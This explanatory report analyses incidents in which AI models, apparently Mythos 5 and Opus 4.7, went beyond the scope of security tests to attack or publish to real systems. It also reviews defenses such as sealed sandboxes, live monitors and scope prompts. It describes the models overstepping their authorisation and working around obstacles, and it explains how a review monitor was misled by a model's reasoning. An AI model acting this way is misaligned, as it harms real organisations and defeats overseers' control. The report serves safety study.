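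The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence in the results of only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize evidence of real systems, but did so far less often while working on its task.

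Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the original record after changing what it had just seen. At the point just before Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It stopped using that route only when it saw an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

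Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made little difference, but clues about permission had a much larger effect.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
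| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In nearly all of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach, and it almost never questioned this. When researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

The experiments also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, that the research model stopped after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic notes that the model might have stopped later in many of the other reruns, but the company can't tell.

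These experiments have limits. A restarted model begins with a long record of its own bad behavior, which may encourage it to continue, and Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but considers that evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic's training may have contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and released the version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model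 averaged 4.1. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.

The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named both kinds of failure in August. A closed connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but a model's behavior once online depended on the model as well as the test. AISI's case supports this, because the connection there was opened on purpose and Mythos 5 still went far beyond the task, although AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Gemini's behavior also suggests that a model can stop in time, if Google's account is right. The January incident fits the first explanation better than the others do, since that model tried to quit and the harness prevented it.

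The September assessment is more believable than the July one because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic, though Anthropic was still assessing its own models.

### What the new defenses would have prevented

The simplest defense is to check that the sandbox is sealed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run security evaluations without internet access by default, to allow a connection only to the tested model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. A working connection check would have prevented every case at Irregular. It would not have helped AISI, which knew the connection was open, and it offers less protection against agents that find an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. For tests that need the internet, AISI's finer network controls are the closest substitute. They will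 have to distinguish downloading a tool from posting something, because a site such as GitHub allows both.

Checks on vendors address the misunderstanding that left the connection open. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new practices. Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to check fictional names again before each run, since someone may register a matching website after the designers choose the name. A better name check would probably have prevented the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but it would have made no difference to Mythos 5, which never mistook a real company for its target.

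Human CTF players usually get written rules about which machines they may attack, but none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents set such limits. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It also wants testers to tell agents not to use the internet, rather than tell them that they have no internet access. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if an agent turns out to have access.

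Judging by the reruns, a written scope would very likely have stopped Opus 4.7 but would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so instructions given at the beginning could become much less effective later in the run. AISI's experience also shows that a scope has to cover the internet explicitly.

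Live monitoring doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, then ends the run and alerts a person. Mythos 5 reached the internet around its 30th action and published the package around its 1,400th, so a monitor that reacted to the connection could have ended the run long before the package was published. The unsanctioned activity at AISI went on for up to three days, and live monitoring could have ended it much sooner.

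Forbidden hacking is hard to tell from the hacking that the test requires. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in these tests. Anthropic reports that its new monitor reliably catches the behavior in its incidents, but it built the monitor after finding them. It also tried a filter that blocks risky actions, taken from its coding product Claude Code, and a second monitor that reviews records afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions like those in the incidents.

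| Incident | Actions the filter would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model mentioned the harm |

The review monitor failed to flag Mythos 5's actions because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor spot intentions, but if the model has reached a mistaken conclusion, its reasoning can lead the monitor to the same conclusion.

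Anthropic's earlier audits had never combined a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real with a task that couldn't be solved within its scope, so the company has also added a pre-release test that does this in a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The test could not have closed the connection at Irregular, but it would probably have warned Anthropic about Mythos 5 before anyone gave the model a hacking task with reduced safeguards.

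The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since the AI model running the test tries to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the tested model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would do poorly on this test without harming anyone, but a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was.

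Real evaluations shouldn't contain impossible tasks by accident, and Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable. The research model's task and the January task would both have passed that check, because the first target disappeared after a day and the model itself disabled the second. A working way to quit would have been more useful in both cases. When Anthropic reran the research model's task with a command for ending it without penalty, the model always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone.
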